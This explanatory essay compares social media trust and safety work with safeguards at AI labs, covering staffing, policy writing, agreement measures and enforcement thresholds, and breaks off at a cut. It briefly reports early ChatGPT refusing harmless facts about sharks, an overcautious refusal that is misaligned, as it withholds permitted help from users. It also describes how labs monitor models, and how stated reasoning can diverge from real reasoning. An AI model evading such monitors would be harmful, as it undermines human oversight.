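# What AI Labs Can Learn from Social Media Trust and Safety Teams

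## What trust and safety teams do, and how their people came to AI labs

Trust and safety teams at internet companies write rules for users, find and act on abuse, and handle threats to people. Social media companies began building these teams around 2008. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face many of the same tasks because people use chatbots to write scams and propaganda, and talk to them about suicide. Labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic have filled some of their trust and safety jobs with people who learned the work at Facebook, Google or YouTube.

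The Atlantic Council's *Current State of Trust and Safety* (2023) found no definition of "trust and safety" that holds for every audience. Some people use the term for the teams, and others for the study of how people use the internet to harm each other, "often using products the way they are designed to work". This kind of misuse separates the field from computer security, since neither a harasser nor someone who asks a chatbot for fifty fake reviews needs to break into anything.

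Facebook used the term "integrity" for the engineers, data scientists and researchers who reduce abuse by changing the product and the way it ranks posts. Shulruff and Menking (2026) interviewed 47 people in the field for *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, and report that "trust and safety" seems to be becoming the more common term. They add that, contrary to common belief, most trust and safety professionals are not content moderators, the people who look at posts one by one and decide whether they stay up.

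### The jobs

The Trust and Safety Professional Association (TSPA) lists twelve functions in *Key Functions and Roles*, some of them shared with lawyers and advertising staff. *An Introduction to Trust and Safety* (Stamos, 2026) uses four: policy and research, product and engineering, operations, and investigations. (Alex Stamos was Facebook's chief security officer and now teaches the subject at Stanford.) Crisis response, which TSPA includes under operations, is worth treating as a fifth function because it works on a different timescale from the rest.

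When a wave of fake job offers appears on a social network, policy writers decide what separates a fake offer from a real but badly paid one. According to the Atlantic Council, they usually write a general version of the rule for the public and a more detailed one for the staff who apply it. Operations staff, many of them contractors, review suspicious posts, remove the fakes, hear appeals, and check the quality of each other's decisions. Investigators try to find out who is behind the posts, and may discover that two hundred accounts belong to one gang. They also handle requests from the police. Integrity engineers build the program that detects the next fake offer, or change the product so that a day-old account can't message a thousand strangers. Crisis response staff have to act immediately if a victim has agreed to meet the "employer" that night.

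The engineers' program is a classifier, which scores content or behaviour by how likely it is to break a rule. Banks use classifiers to check card payments for fraud, and their example helps explain three more terms. The threshold is the score above which the bank acts, such as by blocking the card. A false positive is a harmless payment that the classifier flags, such as the hotel bill of a customer on holiday. The base rate is the share of all checked payments that are fraudulent.

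When fraud is rare, even an accurate detection program can block far more honest payments than fraudulent ones. Suppose one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, and the program catches every fraud while wrongly flagging only 1% of honest payments. Out of a million payments, it flags all 1,000 frauds and 9,990 honest purchases, so about ten of every eleven customers it blocks are honest. The bank can raise the threshold to block fewer honest customers, but then it will normally miss some fraud.

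### The same jobs at a lab

A gang that makes fake job offers may use an AI lab's model to draft them before posting them on a social network. The lab's staff do much the same work as the network's trust and safety team, though they divide it up differently.

Anthropic puts most of its trust and safety work in one organisation called Safeguards. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a team that writes the usage policy (the rules for customers), advises the people who train Claude, the company's model, on how it should behave, tests new models before release, and runs classifiers on live conversations. The classifiers are versions of Claude, and they must process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. When a classifier flags a conversation, the company can give the model extra instructions, stop its answer, warn the user or close the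 account. Investigators in the same organisation handle the worst cases. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how they detect the activity, investigate it, work out who is responsible where the evidence allows, ban the accounts, improve the defences, and share the findings.

OpenAI divides trust and safety work among several teams, whose names would be familiar to people who have worked at social media platforms. OpenAI's *Protection Scientist Engineer, Integrity*, a job advertisement, describes an Integrity team that builds detection systems for threats ranging from scams to biological weapons. OpenAI's *Trust & Safety Operations Analyst, Ads* shows that the Trust & Safety Operations unit now also recruits for advertising. A team called Intelligence and Investigations, or I2, handles investigations.

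Labs also employ red teams, who attack a product on purpose to find its weaknesses before others do. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* mentions a Frontier Red Team and testing by outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI uses "preparedness" to mean judging whether a new model could help cause a catastrophe. As Stamos (2026) summarises it in *AI Safety Part I*, OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical risks, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or more than $100 billion in damage.

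| Job | On a social media platform | At a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| Policy writing | Rules on what users may post, plus detailed guidance for reviewers | A usage policy for customers, and written principles for how the model itself behaves |
| Operations | Daily review of posts and accounts, appeals, quality checks, management of contractors | Safeguards enforcement at Anthropic; Trust & Safety Operations at OpenAI |
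| Investigations | Tracing networks of abusive accounts, working with police | Threat intelligence at Anthropic; Intelligence and Investigations at OpenAI |
| Integrity engineering | Classifiers, reporting tools, safer product design, attacks on designs before launch | Classifiers on prompts and answers, safeguards research, red teams |
| Crisis response | Urgent cases, including help for people in danger | Investigators on call; preparedness work before a model's release |

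The rows don't all fit equally well. Investigations match closely because training can't prevent all misuse. Ben Nimmo, an investigator on I2, explained why at an event that OpenAI (2026) recorded. Some requests are so dangerous that the company trains the model to refuse them outright. But a voter may ask for a tweet supporting a candidate, and so may someone linked to Chinese law enforcement who plans to post it from a fake American account. The model receives nearly the same request both times. Nimmo thinks refusing every political tweet would be overkill, so somebody has to work out who is asking and what they do with the answer, a problem platforms have had for years.

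Experience writing platform policy applies only partly to AI labs. A platform writes rules for its users and responds when they break them. A lab does this too, but it also trains the model that produces the text, which a social network can't do with its users.

Crisis response and preparedness are the loosest match. Labs do have people on call. Another job advertisement, OpenAI's *Technical Abuse Investigator*, includes joining a rotation that handles urgent escalations. But preparedness work starts before anything has happened, and it concerns harms much larger than any single emergency on a platform.

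Misalignment is when a model pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend. Stamos separates this from trust and safety, which deals with people using AI to cause harm rather than the AI system causing it itself. Integrity Institute's *What Does the Trust & Safety Team at OpenAI do?*, written by the head of a group for platform integrity workers, counts alignment as integrity work too, because both are about structure, trade-offs and incentives. That seems too broad, since much of platform practice assumes a human user with an account that the company can close. In practice, though, the same team may work on both. When Anthropic announced its Safeguards Research Team, it gave the team the job of monitoring for both misuse and misalignment.

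### From the first moderators to chatbots

Fraud and spam are about as old as email and online shopping, and companies were fighting them well before anyone spoke of trust and safety. The social media teams started small. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's short biography *Dave Willner*, Willner joined Facebook in 2008 to help users reset their passwords. He then joined the company's original team of moderators and wrote its first systematic content policies. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* credits Charlotte Willner, now head of the professional association, with building Facebook's first safety operations team.

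By the mid-2010s, the largest social media companies had hundreds of employees and thousands of contractors working on trust and safety, according to Citron and Waldman in *The Evolution of Trust and Safety*. These employees came from fields including law, social science, engineering and law enforcement.

Investigators then took on a much larger role after Russia's campaign around the 2016 US election. In the OpenAI recording, Nimmo describes the classic troll farm as a couple of hundred Russians in a room in St Petersburg, all running accounts that pose as Americans. Most of their posts were opinions any voter might write, neither false nor hateful, so a reviewer who judged each post by the content rules would have had little reason to remove it. The accounts were deceptive because they hid who was posting. Finding that out takes people who can trace links between accounts, and this work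 became a profession in the years after 2016. Nimmo himself worked at a research lab at the Atlantic Council and at the analysis firm Graphika before becoming global lead of threat intelligence at Meta, Facebook's parent company.

The field gained conferences, a journal and a professional association with more than 2,000 members. The platforms began cutting staff in 2022. Citron and Waldman argue that the work is turning into legal compliance, with paperwork replacing efforts to make products safer.

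OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, in the middle of those cuts, but its safety hiring had begun earlier. Willner started there as a consultant after leaving Airbnb in 2021 and became its first head of trust and safety. The Integrity Institute, which interviewed Willner and a colleague around the release of GPT-4, says the early work included both considering what powerful AI means for humanity and stopping an image generator from drawing penises on launch day.

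### Who moved

About three years after ChatGPT's release, The Information searched LinkedIn and found roughly 630 people who listed OpenAI as their employer and had previously worked for Meta. That was about a fifth of OpenAI's staff of some 3,000. The former Meta employees had their own channel on Slack, the company's internal chat system.

The 630 could just as well have brought a social media company's appetite for growth as its experience of dealing with abuse. The count covers every kind of job and depends on what people write on their own profiles. The article is mostly about business, and links the arrivals to Meta's methods for raising revenue and user numbers. Fidji Simo, a former head of Facebook who had come to run OpenAI's applications, told staff that she did not want to repeat her time at Meta, but some of them remained uneasy. Fortune's *OpenAI hired a wave of powerful female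 executives* (2026) reports that Simo has since left that role.

Safety staff must be a small part of the total. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated that everyone working on safety at the AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. This is a columnist's estimate, but even if it is off by a factor of two, most of the former Meta employees at OpenAI must be working on something other than safety.

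Dave Willner left Facebook in 2013, built the community policy team at Airbnb from 2015 to 2021, and then went to OpenAI. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Dave Willner*, he has since co-founded Zentropi, a company whose small language model sorts content based on a written policy. The model addresses a problem he had at Facebook, where it was hard to get many reviewers to apply one rule in the same way.

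Nimmo moved from Meta to OpenAI in February 2024. A Sun Journal profile that year reported that many saw the hire as an attempt to avoid the mistakes social media companies had made in earlier elections. It also reported that he was one of a handful of people working full-time on threat investigations at OpenAI, while Meta had a far larger team. By June 2026, he was describing colleagues who specialised in child safety, scams, terrorism and violence.

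At Anthropic, two people who run large parts of this work have similar histories. Colleen Mearn heads Safeguards Enforcement and Operations. She began as an FBI analyst, then led policy and enforcement at YouTube for areas such as medical misinformation and ran trust and safety operations at the audio app Clubhouse, according to the McCourt School of Public Policy's *Colleen Reding Mearn*. Jacob Klein heads threat intelligence. He previously worked on violent extremism at Google and built up the trust and safety organisation at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, according to the RSA Conference's *Jacob Klein*.

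Willner had left Facebook eight years before he began working with OpenAI, and Mearn and Klein each had another employer between Google's companies and Anthropic. Their careers don't fit well with the idea that labs hired the safety staff platforms had laid off, though that may be true of some more junior people.

People who move to AI labs can bring methods, habits and contacts. One method is Nimmo's rule of thumb, to look for deception and hidden coordination and ignore opinions, which works on a chatbot's users much as it did on Facebook's. One habit is counting the harms a system missed as well as its false positives. OpenAI asks for both in its Integrity job advertisement and names trust and safety investigations as a relevant background. Contacts are harder to document but probably matter a good deal. A propaganda operation that writes its posts with ChatGPT and publishes them on Facebook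 leaves traces at two companies, and an investigator who has worked at both knows whom to contact at each.

None of this proves that the newcomers changed what the labs do. The similarity between the table's two columns is weak evidence, because any company with millions of users and some determined abusers would need reviewers, investigators and someone on call, regardless of its staff's backgrounds. Better evidence would be a record of who argued for a particular decision, such as a delayed launch or a rewritten rule. A senior title doesn't guarantee much influence either. Shulruff and Menking heard from platform staff about carrying responsibility with limited autonomy, and that can happen just as easily at a lab.

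Chloé Bakalar joined Facebook in 2019. As chief ethicist, she developed the company's approach to ethics in its AI products, according to the Princeton CITP's *Chloé Bakalar*. She moved to OpenAI as head of ethics in August 2025 and left in July 2026. The Financial Times' *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* cited a person familiar with the role who said that she was the company's only dedicated ethicist and had not been replaced. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that other safety figures, including the head of safety systems, left around the same time.

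OpenAI responded that no single person or team is responsible for ethics there. Bakalar had made a similar point at a conference, saying that no AI developer should have a single person as its moral centre. She declined to comment on leaving, so outsiders can't tell whether her work had spread through the company by then or had never been adopted.

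## Writing rules that many reviewers apply the same way

Dave Willner, who wrote Facebook's first systematic content policies, thinks people spend too much time arguing about what the rules should be. In a talk at Harvard, which Iyer (2024) published as *Transcript*, he divided moderation into choosing values (deciding what a platform should allow) and sorting cases (deciding whether a particular post is allowed). Everybody has values and can argue about them, but Willner claims that moderation mostly fails at sorting.

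One of his examples is Facebook's dispute over breastfeeding photos in 2009 and 2010. He found it harder to get reviewers to distinguish consistently between breastfeeding and other nudity than to decide whether mothers should be able to post the photos. The dispute over "Napalm Girl", a Pulitzer Prize-winning photo of a naked child after an attack in Vietnam, was similar. Most people would agree that Facebook should allow prize-winning news photos, but reviewers can't tell from the image that it won a prize. They would all have to know that already to apply the rule the same way.

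Willner reports that Facebook asked twelve full-time employees, without letting them confer, which images the company should report to NCMEC, the American clearing house for images of child sexual abuse. They had been doing this work for a year, but they agreed only about 40% of the time.

Willner recalled this figure in a talk and didn't explain how he calculated it. He probably meant that all twelve people gave the same answer on about 40% of the images. If everyone judged every image, the figure can't be the average agreement between two members of the group, because even a six-six split on a yes-or-no question leaves 30 of the 66 possible pairs agreeing, or 45%, and any other split gives more. Agreement among all twelve on 40% of images is less alarming than it sounds. Twelve people who were each right 93% of the time, and made their mistakes independently, would all be right on only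 42% of images. Still, a 7% error rate is high when the decision is whether to report someone for child abuse.

When Facebook first tried to outsource nudity review to India, its rules listed specific things to remove and then told reviewers to take down anything else that was "sexually explicit". The reviewers began removing photos of people kissing and holding hands.

Willner treats this as a sorting failure, but it was also a disagreement about values, since the two groups had different ideas of what counts as explicit. The company had left each reader to decide what the word meant. It seems that a company hasn't finished choosing its values until strangers can apply them the same way. Willner also has a commercial interest in the importance of sorting, since he co-founded Zentropi, which makes a model that does it.

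Reviewers' working conditions make consistency harder. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) describes reviewers who have seconds to apply complex, often-changing policies from memory. Willner says most people read the rules once, then rely on a rough mental version until someone corrects them. He thinks reviewers can use a policy of five or six pages at most. Yet the one-page checklist Facebook's reviewers used in 2010 eventually grew to hundreds of pages, according to Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?* Each new exception made the rules more exact but harder to remember.

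### Turning a principle into a usable rule

*CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a format for writing rules that different readers should apply the same way. Each rule has a definition of the harm, a list of what breaks the rule, a list of exceptions, and some borderline examples. A rule should depend only on what a reader can see in the post, so the format excludes any test that would require a reviewer to check whether a claim is true or guess what the post's author intended.

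For the fake job offers in the previous section, "No deceptive job offers" is a reasonable principle, but a reviewer can't see deception. A more usable draft would tell reviewers to remove any post that offers paid work and asks applicants for money or a bank password before an interview. It would make an exception for people who quote such an offer to warn others. The examples might include a post for a badly paid job with an unpaid trial shift, which stays up, and a post from a recruiter who wants a deposit "to book your flight", which comes down.

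A gang that reads the draft can evade it by asking for the money after the interview. Rules based on visible features are easier to apply but also easier to evade, which is a good reason to share the most detailed version only with staff.

Next, several people label the same posts without seeing each other's answers. The sample should include many borderline cases, because the team learns little from easy ones. The policy writer then goes through the disagreements to see whether a reviewer overlooked a sentence in the rule and needs training, or whether both reviewers read it carefully but understood it differently, in which case the rule needs rewriting. The team repeats the exercise with new posts, because people will remember the answers to the old ones.

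To know whether a rewrite helped, the team needs a measure of agreement. The simplest is the share of posts on which two reviewers give the same answer, but it can be misleading when violations are rare. Two people who remove almost nothing will agree on most posts even if they never remove the same one. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

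A kappa of 1 means the reviewers agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance. Suppose two reviewers, Ana and Ben, both label the same 100 posts using the first draft of the job-offer rule, then both label the same 100 new posts using the rewritten rule. Each reviewer removes ten posts from each set.

| | First draft | Rewritten rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both remove | 4 | 8 |
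| Only Ana removes | 6 | 2 |
| Only Ben removes | 6 | 2 |
| Both keep | 84 | 88 |
| Observed agreement | 88% | 96% |
| Chance agreement | 82% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.78 |

Chance agreement is 82% because two people who each remove a random tenth of posts would both remove 1% (0.1 × 0.1) and both keep 81% (0.9 × 0.9). For the first draft, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. Ana and Ben removed the same post only four times, although their 88% agreement rate looked respectable. The rewrite raised raw agreement by eight points but more than doubled kappa.

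Cohen's kappa works for two reviewers, and larger groups need a related measure such as Fleiss' kappa. Different measures can give very different scores for the same labels. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, would give Ana and Ben 0.85 on the first draft. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports both kinds of score for an experiment with the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. Two AI models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, reached an AC1 of 0.78 on posts that had been moderated. When human annotators judged which model had made the better decision, their kappa was 0.27. These two scores don't show that the models were more consistent than the people, because both the task and the measure were different.

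Reviewers can agree with each other and still be wrong. The people who removed the kissing photos may have agreed perfectly. So the policy writer should label the sample too, and compare the reviewers' labels with that answer key as well as with each other.

This takes a lot of people's time, and Chakrabarti and colleagues automated part of it. They wrote a policy and asked a language model to reword it completely without changing the meaning. A program built on GPT-4 then labelled the same posts under each version. People reviewed only the posts that received different labels, worked out which wording had caused the difference, and revised the policy.

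They repeated this until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 score above 0.9. F1 is high only when both precision (the share of flagged items that really break the rule) and recall (the share of rule-breaking items that get flagged) are high. The method finds ambiguous sentences quickly, but it can miss a misreading that occurs under both versions, such as a program labeling kissing as explicit.

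### Letting a language model read the policy

People label thousands of posts, and a conventional classifier learns from those labels, rather than from the policy itself, to predict how a reviewer would label the next post. It also learns the reviewers' mistakes, and it produces a score without an explanation. When the policy changes, the reviewers have to learn the new version and then label enough new examples to retrain the classifier. Just Security reports that retraining the reviewers can take months.

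A platform can give a language model the written policy and one post, and ask whether the post breaks the policy. Staff change the rule by editing the document. Willner compares the old way of drafting policy to astrology, because writers had to guess how moderators would react to their words. Now writers can try two wordings on the same posts and compare the results immediately.

He says that in 2022 he and a few OpenAI engineers needed only a week or two to get GPT-4 to match his own decisions more than 90% of the time. It's hard to tell how good that was without the base rate, because in the job-offer sample, a program that never removed anything would match Ana on 90% of posts. In OpenAI's own 2023 comparison, which Just Security describes, GPT-4 did about as well as lightly trained reviewers and worse than experienced ones.

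More detailed measurements came in 2025 from tests of CoPE, a Zentropi model small enough to run on a single consumer-grade graphics card. Chakrabarti and colleagues trained it on policies that contradict each other, so that the same post breaks one policy and complies with another. The model therefore has to use the policy text it is given and can't succeed just by learning what hate speech usually looks like. On hate speech, CoPE reached an F1 of 91%, against 87% for the much larger GPT-4o. On an outside set of hate speech examples, the two tied at 84%.

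CoPE did worse on harassment, with an F1 of 73%. Chakrabarti and colleagues aren't sure whether the data or the subject caused the lower score. Willner's talk suggests the subject may be hard partly because outsiders can't always tell what a remark means. Someone who calls a friend an elephant could mean that the friend is old, wise or Republican, and only the two of them know which.

The tests covered only English and compared CoPE with GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The researchers also drafted most of the test policies with the same careful method they used for the training policies. The results therefore show how well CoPE applies clear rules, and a platform with vague rules should expect worse results.

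In October 2025, OpenAI released its own models for the job, gpt-oss-safeguard. Unlike CoPE, which answers only yes or no, they write out their reasoning before giving a label. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which a model had to apply several policies to a text at once and get every label right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model did this 46.3% of the time, slightly better than the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking at 43.2%. Safety Reasoner, a model that OpenAI uses internally, scored 52.2%.

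Those figures look poor partly because, as with Willner's 40%, one wrong label makes the whole answer count as wrong. On OpenAI's older moderation test, which doesn't score answers this way, gpt-oss-safeguard reached an F1 of 82.9%.

OpenAI still found that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can do better than a model that reads a policy. Reading a policy for every message is also slow and expensive, so the company uses smaller classifiers to choose which messages Safety Reasoner checks. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the new models for subtle harms, risks with few examples, and cases where a good explanation matters more than speed. A lab that discovers a new kind of misuse could have a usable filter within a week, and train a faster one once it has enough examples.

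Using one model also avoids having a thousand reviewers who each remember a slightly different rule. Willner argues that a model's biases at least stay stable long enough for engineers to study, while a human workforce keeps changing. But a model's decisions are more sensitive to the policy's exact wording. *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that minor changes in phrasing or layout can alter decisions on the same posts. It proposes letting similar past cases vote on each new post, so that staff change the policy by relabelling old cases. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) concludes that a written policy in a prompt isn't stable enough by itself and needs thorough testing. A lab therefore needs to rerun the whole labelled sample after every edit, even one that only fixes grammar.

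The models' explanations also need some caution. Willner doesn't mind whether a model's stated reasons reflect real reasoning, because he can use them to find and fix confusing sentences in the policy. Reasons that may not be the real ones are less satisfactory for a user who has lost an account and wants to know why. OpenAI warns that the reasoning its models write out can include language that doesn't reflect the policy they were asked to apply. In the Bluesky experiment, the models cited only a small part of the policy, and when they disagreed about a post, they tended to cite different rules.

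*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight AI systems on reclaimed slurs, which Willner had named as an especially hard case. These are insults that members of the targeted group now use among themselves with pride or affection. The systems were given 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs and labelled by at least five people from the community concerned. None of the systems reliably agreed with the community, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black people. Adding explicit definitions to the prompt changed the systems' explanations more than their decisions.

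Most of the systems in that test are now old, and newer ones may detect tone better. But the annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the group. A moderation system usually lacks that information, and better analysis of the text won't provide it if it isn't there.

### Rules or judgement for the model itself

Willner predicted that better sorting would lead to more fighting about values, since a company that can enforce any rule has no excuse for a bad one. AI labs already have a version of this argument, about whether the documents that describe their models' intended behaviour should mostly set rules or mostly teach judgement.

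OpenAI's document is the Model Spec, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains why the company writes so much down. Some rules are fixed, and neither users nor the businesses that build on the model can override them. Others are defaults that people can change. The company wants rules specific enough that one person can write an answer to a realistic request and another can recognise it as clearly following or breaking them. This is close to the blind-labelling test for reviewers.

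One of OpenAI's examples is a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. To comply, a model must write the plan without first demanding an ethical justification. OpenAI argues that intelligence alone can't settle such questions, because they involve trade-offs on which people disagree. If the only instruction were to be helpful and safe, the model would make the decisions itself and the public would have nothing definite to criticise.

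In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company dropped most of its detailed style guidance but kept firm safety boundaries and an order of priority among instructions. It also acknowledged that its models don't yet fully follow the document.

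Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks this apparent move towards judgement is small. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he still sees the Model Spec as a set of rules for action. He contrasts it with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue, and says the gap between the two companies may have widened.

He also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. Platform experience supports him, because the useful examples in a reviewer's guide are those that sensible people disagreed about before someone wrote down the answer.

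*Speed-Running Content Moderation*, an essay from the evaluation company Forum AI by a former member of Meta's generative AI safety team, makes a stronger case against rules. It argues that platforms spent fifteen years asking whether a post should stay up or come down, when they should have asked what they wanted people to see. A chatbot composes an answer instead of ruling on an existing post, and many answers are possible between full compliance and refusal.

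The essay recommends that labs put most of their effort into training good judgement and use output filters as a last resort. It borrows the "window of reason" standard from a colleague, Robbie Goldfarb. An answer passes if it falls within the range that qualified experts would consider reasonable in that context.

That standard suits a question about grief or a medical diagnosis much better than a list of forbidden phrases would. But someone still has to decide whether an answer is inside the window, and twelve experts may disagree about that, as Facebook's twelve employees did. Forum AI, which sells this kind of evaluation, uses rubrics that experts define. A rubric is a set of rules for graders, so the problem of writing rules that people apply the same way has moved from the model's rules to the graders' rules.

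The same problem affects training. Willner points out that developers commonly shape a model's behaviour by having people or other models pick out good answers, which is a sorting task. When ChatGPT launched, it refused to give facts about sharks because OpenAI had taught it to avoid violence. Someone who favours rules could say that the team forgot an exception for animals, while someone who favours judgement could say that the model had learned a prohibition without the reason for it. The example shows that a broad principle can fail as badly as a narrow rule, but it doesn't settle the dispute.

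Platforms wrote rigid rules largely because they had thousands of reviewers. Chakrabarti and colleagues note that frontline staff mostly aren't allowed to use discretion, because nobody could keep so many people's judgements consistent. A lab that trains one model has much less need for such rules. The "Napalm Girl" case also supports using judgement, because a reviewer who follows a nudity rule exactly will remove the photo.

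However, outsiders can check whether a model broke a published rule, but they can't inspect its character directly. That seems a strong reason to keep fixed, testable rules where a mistake could be catastrophic or a user could lose an account, and to leave tone and most advice to judgement. A lab can test whether it has drawn that boundary well by having several people judge the same model answers independently, then calculating kappa for each part of its document. Where kappa is low, the people grading the model's training answers are probably teaching it several different rules.

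## Detecting violations and acting on them at scale

Even when reviewers agree on what a rule means, the company has to find the posts that break it. Meta told its Oversight Board, a body it set up to review its moderation decisions, that it tried to enforce its content rules about 100 million times a day. The Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program* points out that even with 99% accuracy, Meta would make a million mistakes a day.

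### One post on a platform

A social network may learn of a harmful post, such as a gang's fake job offer, from a user's report or from its own automated scan. Facebook relied mainly on reports in 2016 and later built technology to find harmful posts before users reported them, according to *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* by Guy Rosen, then the company's vice president of integrity.

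The scan covers behaviour as well as content. Early classifiers concentrated on words and images, and people evaded them by misspelling slurs or putting text inside pictures, according to *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, the Forum AI essay. Safety teams therefore turned to behaviour. A misinformation classifier might make little use of a post's text and instead measure how fast, and in what pattern, people reshare it. For the job offer, the best signal may be that a day-old account has sent the same message to 400 strangers.

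The classifier turns these signals into a score, say 0.83. The network might remove posts automatically above 0.95 and leave them alone below 0.60 (all three numbers are invented). This post falls in between, so the network shows it to fewer people and queues it for a human reviewer, who finds the request for a deposit and removes the post.

The network also penalises the account, usually more severely with each violation. A first offence may lead to a warning, while later ones may lead to a temporary loss of features and eventually a ban. A very serious offence can lead to a ban the first time. The account's owner can appeal, and if a second reviewer disagrees with the first, the network restores the post and cancels the penalty.

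A company can also use appeals to find where its system is failing. X's *DSA Transparency Report*, published under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), describes how engineers re-examine an automated rule when the number of posts it catches jumps or falls, or when users start winning more appeals against it.

### Why removal needs more evidence than reduced reach

Facebook set a high threshold for automatic removal because its classifiers could mistake a person describing or condemning hate speech for someone using it. Rosen argues that a low threshold would have harmed the people the rule was meant to protect. When a post fell below the threshold, Facebook could reduce its distribution, stop recommending the group it came from, or ask a person to review it.

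A little algebra shows why one classifier can need several thresholds. Let p be the probability that a post breaks the rule, B the harm that an action prevents if it does, and C the harm the action causes if it doesn't. Acting is worthwhile when:

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C / (B + C)

Suppose wrongly removing a harmless post is nine times as bad as leaving a harmful one up. Then B is 1 and C is 9, and the company should remove a post only if it is at least 90% likely to break the rule. Showing the post to fewer people might prevent half the harm (B = 0.5) and do much less damage if the classifier is wrong (C = 1), so it makes sense when the post is at least 67% likely to break the rule.

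The formula requires the actual probability that a post breaks the rule, and a classifier's score often doesn't match it. Staff have to label a sample of posts that scored around 0.9 to find out whether 90% of them break the rule, or only 60%.

It also helps if the company can undo an action quickly. According to OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024, when a classifier finds a possible image of child sexual abuse, the company takes it down temporarily and a moderator then decides whether it is illegal. Leaving such an image up is very harmful, and a short wait does little harm to an innocent user, so the threshold for taking images down can be low.

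But users can't object to a platform reducing their post's reach if they don't know it has happened. According to the European Commission, the DSA gives people in the EU a right to challenge this "shadow banning" as well as removals.

### One request at a lab

Now suppose the gang asks a chatbot for ten advertisements for warehouse jobs, each asking applicants for a refundable deposit.

Automated systems can check a request before or while the model answers it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Systems can also redirect a conversation instead of blocking it. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a router that sends conversations showing acute distress to a model better suited to them.

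Next, the model's training may lead it to refuse, or to write an honest advertisement that leaves out the deposit. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) explains that Claude learns why content is harmful, instead of memorising a list of banned topics, so that it can recognise a disguised harmful request. But a request for a job advertisement may need no disguise, and the model could easily comply.

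The security vendor NeuralTrust describes a further check on answers from GPT-5.6, a predecessor of OpenAI's current GPT-6 models. Classifiers monitor the model's internal activity as it writes, and if the pattern suggests that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to continue. OpenAI also uses a fast classifier and a slower reasoning model to screen every conversation for dangerous cybersecurity and biology content. The gang's job advertisements concern neither topic, so this screening would probably not flag them.

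An outside test suggests that training alone isn't enough for dangerous topics. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that, without its filters, the model occasionally included potentially hazardous information in its answers, such as an analysis of the pandemic potential of viral mutations. The best systems on SecureBio's test correctly refuse more than 90% of high-risk prompts by combining training with filters.

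Reviewing the whole account is the most likely way to catch the gang. One job advertisement looks innocent, but forty in six languages under different company names look suspicious. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 mentions automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models for businesses, also looks for such patterns. According to its *Abuse monitoring*, it first classifies prompts and answers, then uses the results to look for recurring abuse.

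At OpenAI, trained staff read what its systems flag, along with the surrounding conversation and the account's past behaviour. They can dismiss the case, pass it on for closer review or ban the user, and the company refers a few cases to the police. A ban can cover the person's other accounts, and the company tries to stop them opening new ones.

OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes warnings and blocked answers as the typical responses to violations, and bans as a rare response to egregious behaviour. An automated system counts each account's violations and sends the warnings.

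### What changes without a feed

The Forum AI essay explains why the platform method doesn't fully transfer to AI labs. A social network can intervene in its inventory (the posts it hosts), ranking (which posts appear first), recommendations and advertising. Companies apply stricter standards to posts they promote to new people than to posts from accounts that users have chosen to follow. A network might therefore leave a dubious job offer on the gang's own page but not recommend it to anyone.

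In a chatbot, a single model writes the text, selects one answer from many possible ones, and suggests what the user might ask next. The lab can't host an answer without promoting it, because the only person who will see the answer has already asked for it.

Private chats also lack the sharing patterns that platforms found useful. Nobody reshares a message in a one-to-one conversation, so a lab can't use a classifier that measures the speed of resharing. It has to rely much more on the words, and platforms found that users could easily disguise those.

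Labs do have the advantage of more evidence about each person. A social network usually sees only the finished job offer, while a lab also sees the drafts, the corrections and sometimes the user's stated purpose. But labs get this evidence by reading conversations that many people regard as private.

Labs can also use social media's enforcement methods where they run something like a platform. OpenAI's GPT Store is a public directory of customised chatbots that users build. OpenAI can keep a dubious chatbot off the store's home page, remove it from the store, or restrict it to its creator. These options closely resemble the way social media companies reduce a post's reach and then remove it.

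### Looking for one user in a million

The hardest cases for any of these systems are harms that are very serious and very rare. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. All other numbers in the following example are invented.

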